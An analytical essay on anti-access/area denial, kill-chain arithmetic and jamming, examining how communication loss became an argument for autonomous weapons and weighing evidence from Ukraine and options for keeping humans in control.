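# Anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) and the case for military AI autonomy

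## What anti-access and area denial mean, and how a denial network works

Anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) is the US military's name for an adversary's effort to keep American forces out of a region, or to stop them acting freely once they are inside it. Adversaries do this mostly with familiar equipment, such as missiles, mines, submarines, air defenses, and the sensors and radios that connect them. The problem is greatest for a country that fights far from home, as the United States nearly always does. Military planners use the term "power projection" for sending forces a long way and keeping them supplied. Since 2014 some American analysts have also used A2/AD to argue for robotic and autonomous weapons, because an adversary who can defend a region this way can probably also jam the radio links that people use to control machines.

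Anti-access (A2) is meant to keep US forces from entering a theater of operations, while area denial (AD) is meant to take away their freedom of action in the narrower area that the enemy directly controls. Krepinevich, Watts and Work (2003) drew this distinction in *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. Robert Work later became deputy secretary of defense and an advocate of robotic warfare. The Pentagon's 2012 Joint Operational Access Concept added that anti-access usually works at long range and area denial at shorter range.

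A missile salvo against an airfield that American fighters would fly from is anti-access, and mines off a landing beach are area denial. Other examples of area denial in the 2003 report include fighters working with surface-to-air missiles, artillery fire on troops who have just landed and not yet spread out, coastal submarines, and small attack craft. The two categories sometimes overlap. Krepinevich and colleagues listed anti-ship ballistic missiles under area denial, though a missile that can reach a carrier far out at sea also does much to keep the carrier from arriving.

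### Where the worry came from

The 2003 report starts with the two wars in which US-led coalitions routed the Iraqi army. Both times, Iraq had let them assemble troops, aircraft and supplies in the region without interference. Krepinevich and colleagues expected later opponents to learn from this and attack while the forces were still gathering. They quote V. K. Nair, a retired Indian brigadier, who had already written in 1992 that access to forward bases was the Achilles heel of American operations and that India should study how to exploit it.

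They argued that American forces had long depended on a handful of large, fixed ports and airfields to enter a theater, and that commercial satellite services were now giving even poor states the means to locate them in advance. A moderate number of ballistic and cruise missiles could then threaten those sites. Each available base was more valuable because allies could refuse access. In 1998, Saudi Arabia and Turkey refused to let the United States launch air strikes on Iraq from their soil. The three considered the objection that the threat was overblown and would not arrive before 2020, but thought it a huge gamble to plan on that.

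The idea was ten years old by then. In November 1993 Michael Vickers wrote a paper titled *A Concept for Theater War in 2020* for the Office of Net Assessment, the small Pentagon office that makes long-range comparisons of military power. According to Vickers and Martinage (2001), in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, the paper grew into nine major wargames, played between 1995 and 2000 against an imaginary "large peer competitor" modeled on a rising China. In a November 1996 briefing, summarized by Brown and Furrow (1997) in *Revolution in Military Affairs Conference*, Vickers predicted that three contests would shape warfare in the early twenty-first century: anti-access against new forms of power projection, hiders against finders, and long-range attack against active defense.

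In 2009 the US Air Force and Navy agreed to work on the problem together, and in 2010 CSBA's *AirSea Battle* proposed a two-stage plan for a war with China. American forces would first withstand the opening attack, blind China's sensors and networks, suppress its long-range missiles, and take back the initiative. A longer campaign of distant blockade and increased arms production would follow. The Joint Operational Access Concept then extended the effort to all the services. According to the U.S. Army's *Dempsey explains Joint Operational Access concept in blog* (2012), General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that A2/AD was not new but called it "a defining characteristic of today's operational environment".

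### From finding a target to hitting it

A long-range missile is of little use to someone who does not know where to send it. Soviet theorists saw this early. CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010) credits them with the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a combination of precision missiles, wide-area sensors and automated command. American writers more often speak of a battle network, and they call the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the damage a kill chain. The US military usually counts six steps. Suppose that China wants to hit an American aircraft carrier in the open Pacific:

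1. Find. Some sensor has to pick up a large ship in a very large ocean. China has built over-the-horizon radars for this, which bounce radio waves off the upper atmosphere and so reach far beyond the visible horizon. Satellites, patrol aircraft and submarines can also make the first detection.
2. Fix. The first detection is vague, and a tanker can look much like a carrier on radar. An imaging satellite, an aircraft or a drone has to establish what the ship is and where exactly it lies.
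3. Track. The carrier keeps moving, so sensors have to keep observing it, often handing it over from one to the next, until the weapon arrives.
4. Target. A command post picks a weapon, works out an aim point, obtains permission and sends the order. On land the order can travel through buried fiber-optic cable. To a ship or an aircraft it has to go by radio or satellite.
5. Engage. The launcher fires and the missile corrects its course in flight. China developed a version of its DF-21 ballistic missile that homes in on a ship at the end of its path.
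6. Assess. A satellite or aircraft looks again, and a commander decides whether to fire more.

For an airfield, most of this work is done years ahead. Anyone with satellite pictures can find and fix a runway in peacetime, and nobody needs to track it. The difference between fixed and moving targets matters throughout the A2/AD debate, and people who disagree about the danger of a denial network are often thinking of different targets.

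Tracking a ship is hard because reports of its position go out of date. A ship at 30 knots covers about 9 kilometers in ten minutes and 28 kilometers in half an hour. Since it may have turned in any direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the delay, from roughly 270 square kilometers after ten minutes to about 2,400 after half an hour. Krepinevich and colleagues described a similar contest over time with the roles reversed, in which the enemy tries to lengthen the time American forces need to find and strike mobile missile launchers, and the Americans try to shorten it.

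The steps' probabilities of success also multiply. In an illustrative case where each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker's whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the defender disrupts one step, such as tracking, so that it works only 30% of the time, the chain's probability of success falls by two-thirds, to 0.9⁵ × 0.3, or about 18%.

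Firing more missiles does little to repair this. A bigger salvo can at best make the engagement step certain, which raises the total from 18% to about 20%. If the tracking is wrong, all the missiles fly toward the same wrong patch of sea. A second, independent way of tracking helps much more. If each of two trackers works 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time, and the chain's total rises to about 30%. Militaries therefore have good reason to build networks with several routes through them, and simple multiplication overstates how fragile such networks are. Real failures are also rarely independent, since one powerful jammer can disrupt several steps at once.

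### Two kinds of jamming

American forces depend on such networks at least as much as China's do. CSBA pointed out in *AirSea Battle* that US communications, surveillance and guided weapons all rely on high-bandwidth connections, many of them through satellites that no enemy had ever seriously attacked. It expected China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to open a war partly by disrupting American command networks, and it wanted the United States to open with a "blinding campaign" against the PLA's networks. Each side therefore has good reason to attack the other's links and sensors early, and jamming is one of the cheaper ways to do it.

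Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Two kinds matter especially for uninhabited systems, and writers often fail to distinguish between them.

One kind of jamming targets satellite navigation, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, and radio power falls off with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometers from the receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal transmitting power its signal is about a million times stronger when it arrives. This difference explains why small, cheap jammers work, although military receivers and antennas can offset part of it. Krepinevich and colleagues already expected opponents to place local GPS jammers around whatever they wanted to protect.

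The other kind attacks the command link, the connection through which a human operator controls or supervises an uninhabited system. If a drone is 200 kilometers from its operator's transmitter and 20 kilometers from an enemy jammer of the same power, the jammer's signal reaches it a hundred times stronger than the operator's. The link therefore tends to get worse as the drone approaches the defended area, where the operator needs it most. Directional antennas, frequency hopping and relays all help counter the jamming, and CSBA wanted high-capacity airborne relays to replace lost satellites.

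A drone that loses satellite navigation may drift off course, but its operator can still watch the camera picture, steer by landmarks and decide what to strike. Engineers can also give it other ways to navigate, such as inertial sensors that add up its movements, or software that compares the ground below with a stored map. If the drone loses its command link instead, it may still hold its position to within a few meters, but nobody can see its camera picture or change its orders. Better navigation doesn't solve this problem, so someone has to restore the link or decide beforehand what the drone will do without it.

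### A simulated first strike

Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez, two US Navy commanders, tried to estimate how much damage the missiles could do to American bases in Japan if every link in the chain worked. In *First Strike* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, they argued that the bases are in greater danger than aircraft carriers, which get most of the attention but are difficult to hit while moving.

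They first planned the attack themselves, using Chinese writings on missile doctrine to identify the kinds of target a planner would choose. They then used satellite pictures, base maps and social media to find more than 500 specific targets. They calculated that the attack would need about 230 short-range ballistic missiles for Okinawa, 60 medium-range ones for the other main islands, and 430 cruise missiles. Most of these numbers were well within published estimates of China's stocks. Finally, they modeled the attack with a spreadsheet of interceptions and with a commercial wargame, *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*.

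In the wargame, ballistic missiles took six to nine minutes to reach Japan. They hit almost every major headquarters and almost every American ship in port, some within minutes. In most runs, they cratered the runways at all the major US air bases in Japan, trapping the aircraft there. The attack destroyed more than 200 aircraft on the ground in the first hours.

The defense did badly because it lacked capacity, even though Shugart and Gonzalez made fairly generous assumptions about it. In their spreadsheet, they gave each interceptor an 80% chance of a kill and assumed the defenders fired two at every incoming missile, so a missile that was engaged had only a 4% chance of surviving. But the radar of a Patriot battery, the main short-range defense, could guide only nine interceptors at a time, and the battery had time for three rounds at most. On those figures, one battery could engage about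 thirteen missiles before the rest landed, and several batteries on Okinawa could still engage far fewer than 230.

Other assumptions helped the attacker. The strike came at night and by surprise, the missiles arrived almost together, and about 60% of the American ships based in the region were in port. Surprise matters most, as the two commanders admitted, because with clear warning the United States would probably have sent its fleet to sea. They also set aside the view of some analysts that China had too few truck launchers to fire so many missiles at once. They tested only one way of breaking the chain, shooting down missiles already in flight.

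They then ran the attack again against a stronger defense, with two missile-defense ships, more Patriots, and five batteries of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor system that costs about $1 billion per battery. The Patriots now fired one interceptor at each incoming missile instead of two. The attack could still overwhelm Okinawa, though with less damage, and the defenders could stop almost all the ballistic missiles bound for the rest of Japan. The grim first result therefore depends on the defenses being those of 2017 and being caught off guard.

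RAND, a research organization whose earlier work Shugart and Gonzalez built on, had estimated how long Chinese missile attacks could keep fighters from using Kadena, the big American air base on Okinawa, in a war over Taiwan. The estimate was 4 to 10 days with China's forces of 2010, and 16 to 43 days with those of 2017.

### The quarrel over the name

In *Deconstructing A2AD* (October 2016), Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, announced that the service would stop using the term "A2/AD" on its own. He complained that some people used it to mean an impenetrable zone, while others meant a family of technologies or a strategy. The practice was also old, since navies have always tried to spot and hit each other from farther away. Yoshihara's *Anti-Access in Comparative Perspective* (2014) had made a similar point by comparing China with Imperial Japan and the Soviet Union, and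 had called anti-access a "catchall concept".

Richardson objected most sharply to the word "denial", because it describes what the adversary hopes to do as though it were already done. Briefers showed maps with red arcs off the coasts of China and Iran. The arcs marked how far a missile could fly, but audiences concluded that any ship inside one was lost. To hit anything, the adversary has to complete a chain of events, and an opponent can interrupt any step. Richardson feared that the maps taught officers to think only about fighting from outside the arcs, when the Navy could also fight from inside them, and that a fixation on A2/AD would distract them from the next problem.

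For ships at sea, this seems right to both critics and defenders of the kill-chain arithmetic above. The claim is weaker for Kadena, which is permanently inside the arc and has publicly known coordinates.

Chris Dougherty, who helped write the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, went further in CNAS's *Moving Beyond A2/AD* (2020). Dougherty called the term an intellectual "junk drawer" and proposed replacing it with "exploiting temporal advantage". Dougherty argued that China and Russia are weaker than the United States and its allies worldwide, but that either could be temporarily stronger in its own neighborhood. Each would therefore try to gain local superiority, seize what it wants, and end the war before it loses that advantage. It would disrupt American information and command to gain the advantage, then contest access and attack supply lines to prolong it. Finally, it would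 threaten escalation, including nuclear escalation, to discourage the United States from reversing the result.

This changes the emphasis as well as the label. If the adversary needs only time, a defense that delays American forces by two weeks may succeed even though it never denies them anything. Dougherty also wanted planners to replace the choice between "denied" and "permissive" areas with a scale of risk, which would favor weapons cheap and plentiful enough to lose in the most dangerous places.

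The old term stayed in use despite both attacks. Dougherty noted that it was "alive and well" four years after Richardson's announcement. He thought it quixotic to try to rid the Pentagon of jargon, because a large organization needs shorthand for complicated problems. The proposed replacement was hardly simpler, since it added five new acronyms. Richardson also had no authority over anyone outside the Navy. The naval strategist Sam Tangredi wrote in January 2017 that the admiral had made no headway with the rest of the Department of Defense, particularly its deputy secretary, Robert Work. Work had been using the term for more than 15 years and thought it described the military's main problem very well.

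## How jammed communications became an argument for autonomy

In *20YY* (2014), Work, then chief executive of CNAS, and his colleague Shawn Brimley examined where the A2/AD problem was leading. They predicted that uninhabited and autonomous systems would become central to war, and urged the Pentagon to prepare. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, ran the CNAS research program of the same name. Over the next four years he developed the case for autonomy in two reports, in testimony to Congress and in a book.

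These writers had many reasons for wanting such machines, and jamming is the one most closely tied to A2/AD.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, with the assumptions that each step needs, the argument runs as follows:

1. An adversary can fire guided munitions in salvos large enough to overwhelm the defenses of bases, ships and crewed aircraft. This assumes that it can find its targets and track the ones that move, and that shooting down missiles stays more expensive than firing them.
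2. American forces therefore have to operate from farther away, spread out, and accept losses. This follows only if they still need to fight inside the defended area. A distant blockade would need much less of it.
3. Uninhabited systems suit this kind of fighting, because they can stay out longer than a crew could and nobody aboard dies when one goes down. They must also be cheap enough to lose, and do the job better than submarines, long-range missiles or crewed bombers.
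4. The enemy can jam the command links. The jamming has to defeat even protected links, over a wide enough area and for long enough to matter.
5. The machines must therefore carry out more of the mission alone. This assumes that the mission is worth continuing without a link and that software can do the work well enough.

Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion is modest, because "more of the mission" could mean just flying a route, avoiding a radar, or dividing up an area to search. The argument supports autonomous weapons only with the added premise that the machine should also choose what to attack.

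The assumption about the cost of interception seemed reasonable at the time. Work and Brimley pointed out that firing two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, at every incoming ballistic missile is a losing trade in the long run. They hoped that lasers and electromagnetic rail guns would make defense cheaper. In *Future of Warfare*, his testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Scharre (2015) was less hopeful about lasers, because the ones ready for use produced tens of kilowatts and stopping a ballistic missile would take about a megawatt. He thought rail guns were more promising.

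Scharre also told the senators that bigger and better ships would not solve the problem. The United States had been buying fewer but more capable ships and aircraft, which leaves an enemy with accurate weapons fewer targets to concentrate on. He wanted American forces to disperse, split the work of one expensive platform among several cheaper ones, confuse enemy sensors with decoys, and swarm defenses with many expendable machines.

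Spreading out American forces this way makes them harder to destroy with missiles, but it also gives the enemy more communications links to jam. Several machines that share the work of one aircraft have to exchange data constantly, and Scharre acknowledged that the approach puts a greater burden on protected communications.

### Jamming in *20YY*

Work and Brimley modeled their title on the 20XX wargames, to avoid pointless argument about dates. They based their prediction on four trends:

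- Guided munitions were spreading to other states and to armed groups.
- People and crewed platforms were becoming so expensive that the American military would probably shrink.
- Advances in computing and robotics, mostly commercial, were making uninhabited systems more capable and cheaper.
- Sheer numbers would matter again in battle.

Money is much more prominent than jamming, which is not on the list. Compensation per active-duty service member had risen 57% between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, and even if growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel could consume 46% of the defense budget by 2021. A military that could not afford more people or more crewed ships might still be able to afford many cheap machines. The two conceded that the most advanced uninhabited systems could cost as much as crewed ones, but they expected savings in training and operation.

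Work and Brimley called the need for reliable communications a "common complaint" about uninhabited systems, and they expected engineers to deal with much of it. The Pentagon was investing heavily in jam-resistant satellites, laser communications and small, low-cost receiving terminals. They thought these technologies would ease many worries about controlling machines over long distances, and that short line-of-sight links would keep the machines in a swarm connected to each other even under the heaviest jamming.

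They did say that autonomy would be useful where links to human controllers are fragile, as well as for simple, predictable tasks and where reaction time is critical. But in the swarm attack they describe, the machines jam and deceive the defenses on their own and relay the positions of targets to human controllers, who can authorize lethal attacks. The link to a human therefore still works when lethal force is used, even in a paper that did so much to promote robotic warfare.

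### The Third Offset Strategy

Work became deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest civilian post, a few months after the paper came out. Later in 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to restore the American technological lead. The name refers to two Cold War efforts to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces in Europe, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the new strategy centered on robotics, autonomy and human-machine teams, and Work was its driving force.

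Work clearly brought some of the paper's ideas to the Pentagon. He and Brimley had compared future combat to a form of chess in which people play together with computers, and his vision at the Pentagon drew on the same comparison. The paper's own influence is harder to judge, since he had been working on A2/AD since at least 2003 and would have brought those views to the job anyway.

While in office, Work justified handing decisions to machines mainly by the need for speed and by what rivals might do. "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," he said in March 2016, but he made an exception for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

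Work's position was looser than the quotation suggests. He told Scharre that he had no problem with firing a missile 150 nautical miles at an area containing a Russian battalion and letting it pick among tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles. He also accepted weapons that circle an area looking for targets, provided that commanders had checked the risk to friendly forces. He counted the person who launches such a weapon as the one making the targeting decision. But the circling weapon is plainly autonomous if an autonomous weapon is defined as one that selects and engages targets without further human action.

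Spending on combat drones lagged behind the rhetoric. The Navy had tested the X-47B, an experimental drone that landed itself on an aircraft carrier, but then chose to develop a carrier drone mainly for refueling other planes. Scharre found that, as of 2018, neither the Navy nor the Air Force had a program to build an operational combat drone. He blamed cultural resistance in the services, which welcomed robots for surveillance and supply but rarely for fighting.

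### Reasons that would survive a perfect link

Suppose that nobody could jam anything. Much of the case for uninhabited systems would remain, and so would some of the case for autonomy.

Scharre's *Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014) is mainly about range, endurance and risk. He returned to endurance in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018), his testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. With refueling, an uninhabited aircraft could stay up for 10 to 20 hours or more, far longer than a pilot can in a single-seat fighter, so it could reach China's defenses from a distant base or carrier and wait there for mobile targets. Endurance is a good reason to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but it doesn't require autonomy, because pilots on the ground could fly the aircraft in shifts for just as long.

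The number of people needed to operate drones is a reason to favor autonomy, even with flawless communications. Keeping one Predator or Reaper over an area around the clock took seven to ten pilots and another twenty people to run the sensors, not counting intelligence analysts. At that rate, a hundred such patrols would need roughly 3,000 people. Software that flies the aircraft and divides up the work would let one person command many of them, and it would not need to choose targets to do so.

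Numbers and speed are harder to separate from that choice. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), Scharre argued that swarms could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. No human could steer fifty aircraft around each other in a dogfight, so the aircraft have to coordinate themselves. Militaries already let machines fire when attacks arrive faster than people can respond. At least 30 countries have automated defenses against rockets, missiles and mortars, usually supervised by a person who can stop them.

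In his testimony, Scharre did not use jamming to argue for autonomy. He told the Senate in 2015 that the answer to attacks on networks was more resilient networks, "thin line" backups that could carry a little data when the main links failed, and training for degraded conditions. He discussed autonomous systems mostly in connection with speed. In 2018 he asked the House for stealthy combat drones and a network of airborne relays in case the enemy disrupted satellites. He also wanted more B-21 bombers and attack submarines, so he evidently did not think drones were the only way into a defended region.

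In *Army of None*, Scharre wrote that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally could not jam American drones, but a major military almost certainly could. Jam-resistant radios existed, but their range and bandwidth were too limited to stream high-definition video to bases in the United States. Under these conditions, he argued, "autonomy is a must if robotic systems are to be effective".

### Denial comes in degrees

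That sentence is harder to accept when the link is somewhere between perfect and dead, as it usually will be, because a weak link can still be useful.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, built a program around this middle ground. DARPA (2015) announced Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), software that would let existing drones keep working despite limited bandwidth and interrupted communications. DARPA (2016) planned a later test in which one person would command up to six real aircraft, along with simulated ones, as they searched for, identified and engaged targets. Previously, a drone that lost contact fell back on its last programmed mission, according to I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA's CODE*. With CODE, a team of drones would share information and adapt to new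 targets or threats.

DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre worked out that this would allow still pictures of 10 to 20 kilobytes, which are fuzzy but clear enough for an untrained person to make out a military vehicle. At eight bits to the byte, a 12.5-kilobyte picture is 100 kilobits, so the link can carry one every two seconds. Live video, if assumed to need 2 megabits per second, would take 40 times the link's capacity.

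Nobody could fly a drone by hand over a link that carries one picture every two seconds, but a person could look at a picture and approve an attack, and sending the answer takes almost no bandwidth. Sixteen aircraft sharing the link could each send a picture every 32 seconds. If jamming cut the capacity to a tenth, one picture would take 20 seconds to send. A missile launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour covers about 220 meters in that time, but this may not matter if the drone keeps the launcher in view while waiting.

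A veto needs even less communication than an approval, but if the link drops, an aircraft that may attack unless someone objects can go ahead, while one that must wait for approval cannot. A commander who switches from approvals to vetoes because of jamming therefore lets the aircraft attack when nobody can stop it.

Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, expected jamming but told Scharre that "it won't be necessarily everywhere, all the time". He contrasted a link 1,000 miles long with one between two missiles flying 300 meters apart. At 300 meters, a missile receives its neighbor's signal about 4,400 times more strongly than that of an equally powerful jammer 20 kilometers away. Jammers can be far more powerful than a missile's transmitter, but short links are still much harder to break, and a chain of them could carry messages back to a crewed aircraft outside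 the most dangerous area. Tousley still wanted "some low data rate" to keep a person involved.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center on the law of war, makes the much stronger claim that human approval of each attack cannot be the main safeguard, because electronic warfare removes the conditions that such approval requires. The article makes exceptions for drones controlled through fiber-optic cable and for places without serious jamming. It also argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not really exercising judgment. That objection is serious when the operator is relying on blurry images, but it would apply equally with a perfect connection.

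### What an aircraft can do when the link fails

Even the low-bandwidth link may eventually fail. Engineers must decide in advance what the aircraft will do if that happens, and Scharre listed the questions they face. They have four main choices.

A drone that loses contact can return to base or keep observing, without attacking anyone in either case. Returning is the most cautious choice, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone without shooting at it. If the drone keeps observing, it can deliver its pictures when it regains contact or lands.

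A weapon that has lost its communications link can still strike a fixed target, such as a bunker or a runway, that a human chose before takeoff. Cruise missiles have done this for decades. Nobody can call the weapon back, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

The same can be true even of a moving target. Lockheed Martin's video of its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile shows a sailor launching missiles at particular enemy ships. The missiles lose both communications and GPS, steer around unexpected threats, and sort through several contacts to find those ships. They do this on their own, but their targets were chosen before launch.

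The last of the four options is to let the aircraft search an area for mobile targets and attack whatever fits a description. A human chooses the area and the type of target, and the aircraft picks the individual launcher or radar. Only this option makes the aircraft an autonomous weapon. Scharre also asked whether a drone might fire back when fired at, which belongs in the same category because no human has selected the shooter.

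The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home in on radar signals, but Scharre classed HARM as semi-autonomous and Harpy as fully autonomous because Harpy has more freedom to search. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so someone has to launch it at a radar already known to be there. Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and cover some 500 kilometers, looking for any enemy radar that switches on.

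Mobile launchers and radars make this last choice tempting because they keep American forces out and because nobody can program their positions into a drone before takeoff. A launcher's reported position goes out of date, as a ship's does, although roads limit where the launcher can have gone. If the link is dead, a drone restricted to the other three choices must fly past a launcher it has found. Scharre warned that such restrictions could mean giving up a valuable military advantage.

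Radars are easier to identify because their transmissions reveal them, and a radar that stays silent to avoid attack is not guiding missiles. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, thought a machine could select radars by itself "relatively soon". A launcher parked among trucks and decoys is much harder to recognize. DARPA had a separate program to improve target recognition in radar images, because it considered the false-alarm rate unacceptably high for both people and machines.

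Pentagon policy left open whether weapons could attack without human approval. Work and Brimley had read the guidelines as requiring a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions. Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, explained that it did not forbid autonomous weapons but required senior officials to review new kinds. CODE's publicity was also ambiguous. In one video, the operator approves a strike on an air-defense missile system after checking a photograph and a diagram of the likely damage, with a hospital just outside the danger zone. In another, a team of aircraft under human supervision diverts to attack an unexpected target without requesting further approval.

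The Navy had already tried a weapon that searched for its own targets. From 1982 to 1994 it had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern over the ocean and attack Soviet ships. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on it, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel, and if it found no target, the Navy had wasted an expensive weapon. A drone that can return to base avoids that waste but could still hit the wrong ship. Scharre asked McGrath what feature he would most want in a future missile, and McGrath chose a data link.

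## What happens when the link is cut: evidence, alternatives and risks

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of how jamming affects remotely controlled weapons. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft loaded with explosives that a pilot flies into the target using the onboard camera.

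### How many drones get through

In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, who served with an international drone team in Ukraine, wrote in the magazine War on the Rocks in 2025 that about 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The figure was between 20 and 30% when he included missions that the team called off beforehand because of weather, faults or interference.

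Neither count separates jamming from other causes of failure, such as cheap drones breaking or pilots missing. The figures show that remote control often fails under these conditions but still works often enough to be worth using.

*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, is more pessimistic about the links. It reports that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing that within minutes the Russians will jam the connection or spoof it with a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. But the essay also describes a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used only uncrewed vehicles. Ground vehicles cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed from above. Pilots in separate places followed shared video and timed their actions by hand. The brigade lost no machines to jamming, which the essay attributes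 to careful planning and disciplined communications.

### Guidance for the last part of the flight

Jamming is worst near the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to the jammers around its target. By then the drone has often also dropped so low that hills or buildings block the pilot's signal. Terminal guidance addresses only this part of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it even if the pilot loses the video feed.

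In a March 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's use of military AI, Kateryna Bondar estimated that the share of drones hitting their targets improved from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Bondar relied heavily on interviews, and nobody has published a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the starting point, since a 75% hit rate is less than double the 43% that Jajcay's team achieved.

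Even if the whole gain is real, it supports only a limited kind of autonomy. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person has chosen the target, perhaps seconds before the link fails.

Drones that find their own targets are much rarer. Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, but report that no one has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own once given a goal. A typical strike with one FPV drone still takes three to six people. They think Russia has come closest with the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025 as using onboard AI to search for and select targets. But later in the paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which seems to contradict their report that no one has.

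The *Foreign Affairs* essay estimates that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous human control, alongside millions that are remotely controlled. Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025, so even 9,000 with that capability would be about a quarter of one percent of that year's output.

### A shell that needs no operator

The American Excalibur artillery shell shows that jamming can defeat even a weapon that has no command link. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers toward them using GPS. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025), another RUSI paper, reports that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and that most of the misses came from people reporting the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, Russian electronic warfare had cut the hit rate to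 6%, so a battery needed about 17 shells per hit instead of one or two.

In May 2024, the Washington Post reported a similar collapse, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the rate below 10%. These are wartime records rather than a controlled test, but the fall is too large to be plausibly explained by counting errors.

The remedy for jammed satellite navigation is better navigation, such as inertial sensors or, for a drone, map matching. Neither method requires a machine to decide what to attack. A shell with perfect navigation still goes to the coordinates a person gave it, even if they are wrong. Citing Excalibur as a reason for autonomous weapons confuses the jamming of satellite navigation with the jamming of communications between a weapon and its operator.

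### Ways to keep a person in control

Ukraine's front line is also a poor model for the Pacific in terms of distance. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Okinawa is roughly 600 kilometers from Taiwan, and Guam about 2,700. Methods of control that work well over short distances in Ukraine may be useless in the Pacific.

Some drones unwind a thin fiber-optic cable as they fly, which carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Radio jamming can't block these signals. *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett for West Point's Modern War Institute, mentions photographs of Ukrainian treetops littered with the cable. The cable adds weight that could have been used for explosives or battery, and it can snag or break. Spools typically reach 10 to 20 kilometers. Bare fiber a quarter of a millimeter thick weighs around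 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 kilometers weighs 1.4 kilograms and 600 kilometers would weigh 42 kilograms, far more than a small drone can lift. A boat or a larger aircraft could carry the drone close to its target first, but someone would then have to control that boat or aircraft.

**Directional and frequency-hopping radios.** A directional antenna receives mainly from the direction of the friendly transmitter, and a frequency-hopping radio changes channels in a pattern the enemy doesn't know. Suppose a drone is 550 kilometers from a friendly relay and 50 kilometers from a jammer of equal power. The jammer's signal arrives 121 times stronger than the relay's. If the antenna is a hundred times more sensitive toward the relay than toward the jammer, and hopping forces the jammer to spread its power over a hundred channels, the relay's signal ends up about 80 times stronger. That margin is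 comfortable, but a jammer a thousand times more powerful would erase it, and a large truck or ship might well carry one.

These radios cost more than the simple ones in cheap drones, and using more of their capacity to resist interference leaves less for video. Jamming is also improving. Watling and Sylvia expect software to generate attacks tailored to particular signals, which need less power than simply broadcasting noise. In Ukraine, electronic warfare has already spread down to company level.

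**Airborne relays.** Radio waves at high frequencies travel in roughly straight lines, so the Earth's curve limits their range. An aircraft at 18,000 meters can reach a receiver at sea level about 550 kilometers away. One such relay could connect Okinawa to a low-flying drone near Taiwan. Connecting from Guam would take a chain of three, plus spares to cover refueling, and the last relay would have to fly within reach of Chinese fighters. Scharre suggested in 2015 that high-flying aircraft or airships could substitute for satellites. This is plausible for a low-bandwidth link that carries pictures and approvals, but it would mean defending a few valuable aircraft in a strategy that was supposed to rely on many cheap ones.

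**Targets chosen before launch.** This method works at any distance because the weapon needs no link. It does require good information beforehand and, for the Pacific, a missile with enough range, which is much more expensive than an FPV drone. The target may also move during the flight. A cruise missile that covers 600 kilometers at 900 kilometers per hour arrives after 40 minutes, by which time a launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour could be 27 kilometers away. The missile would work well against a runway but would probably miss the launcher unless it could search for it.

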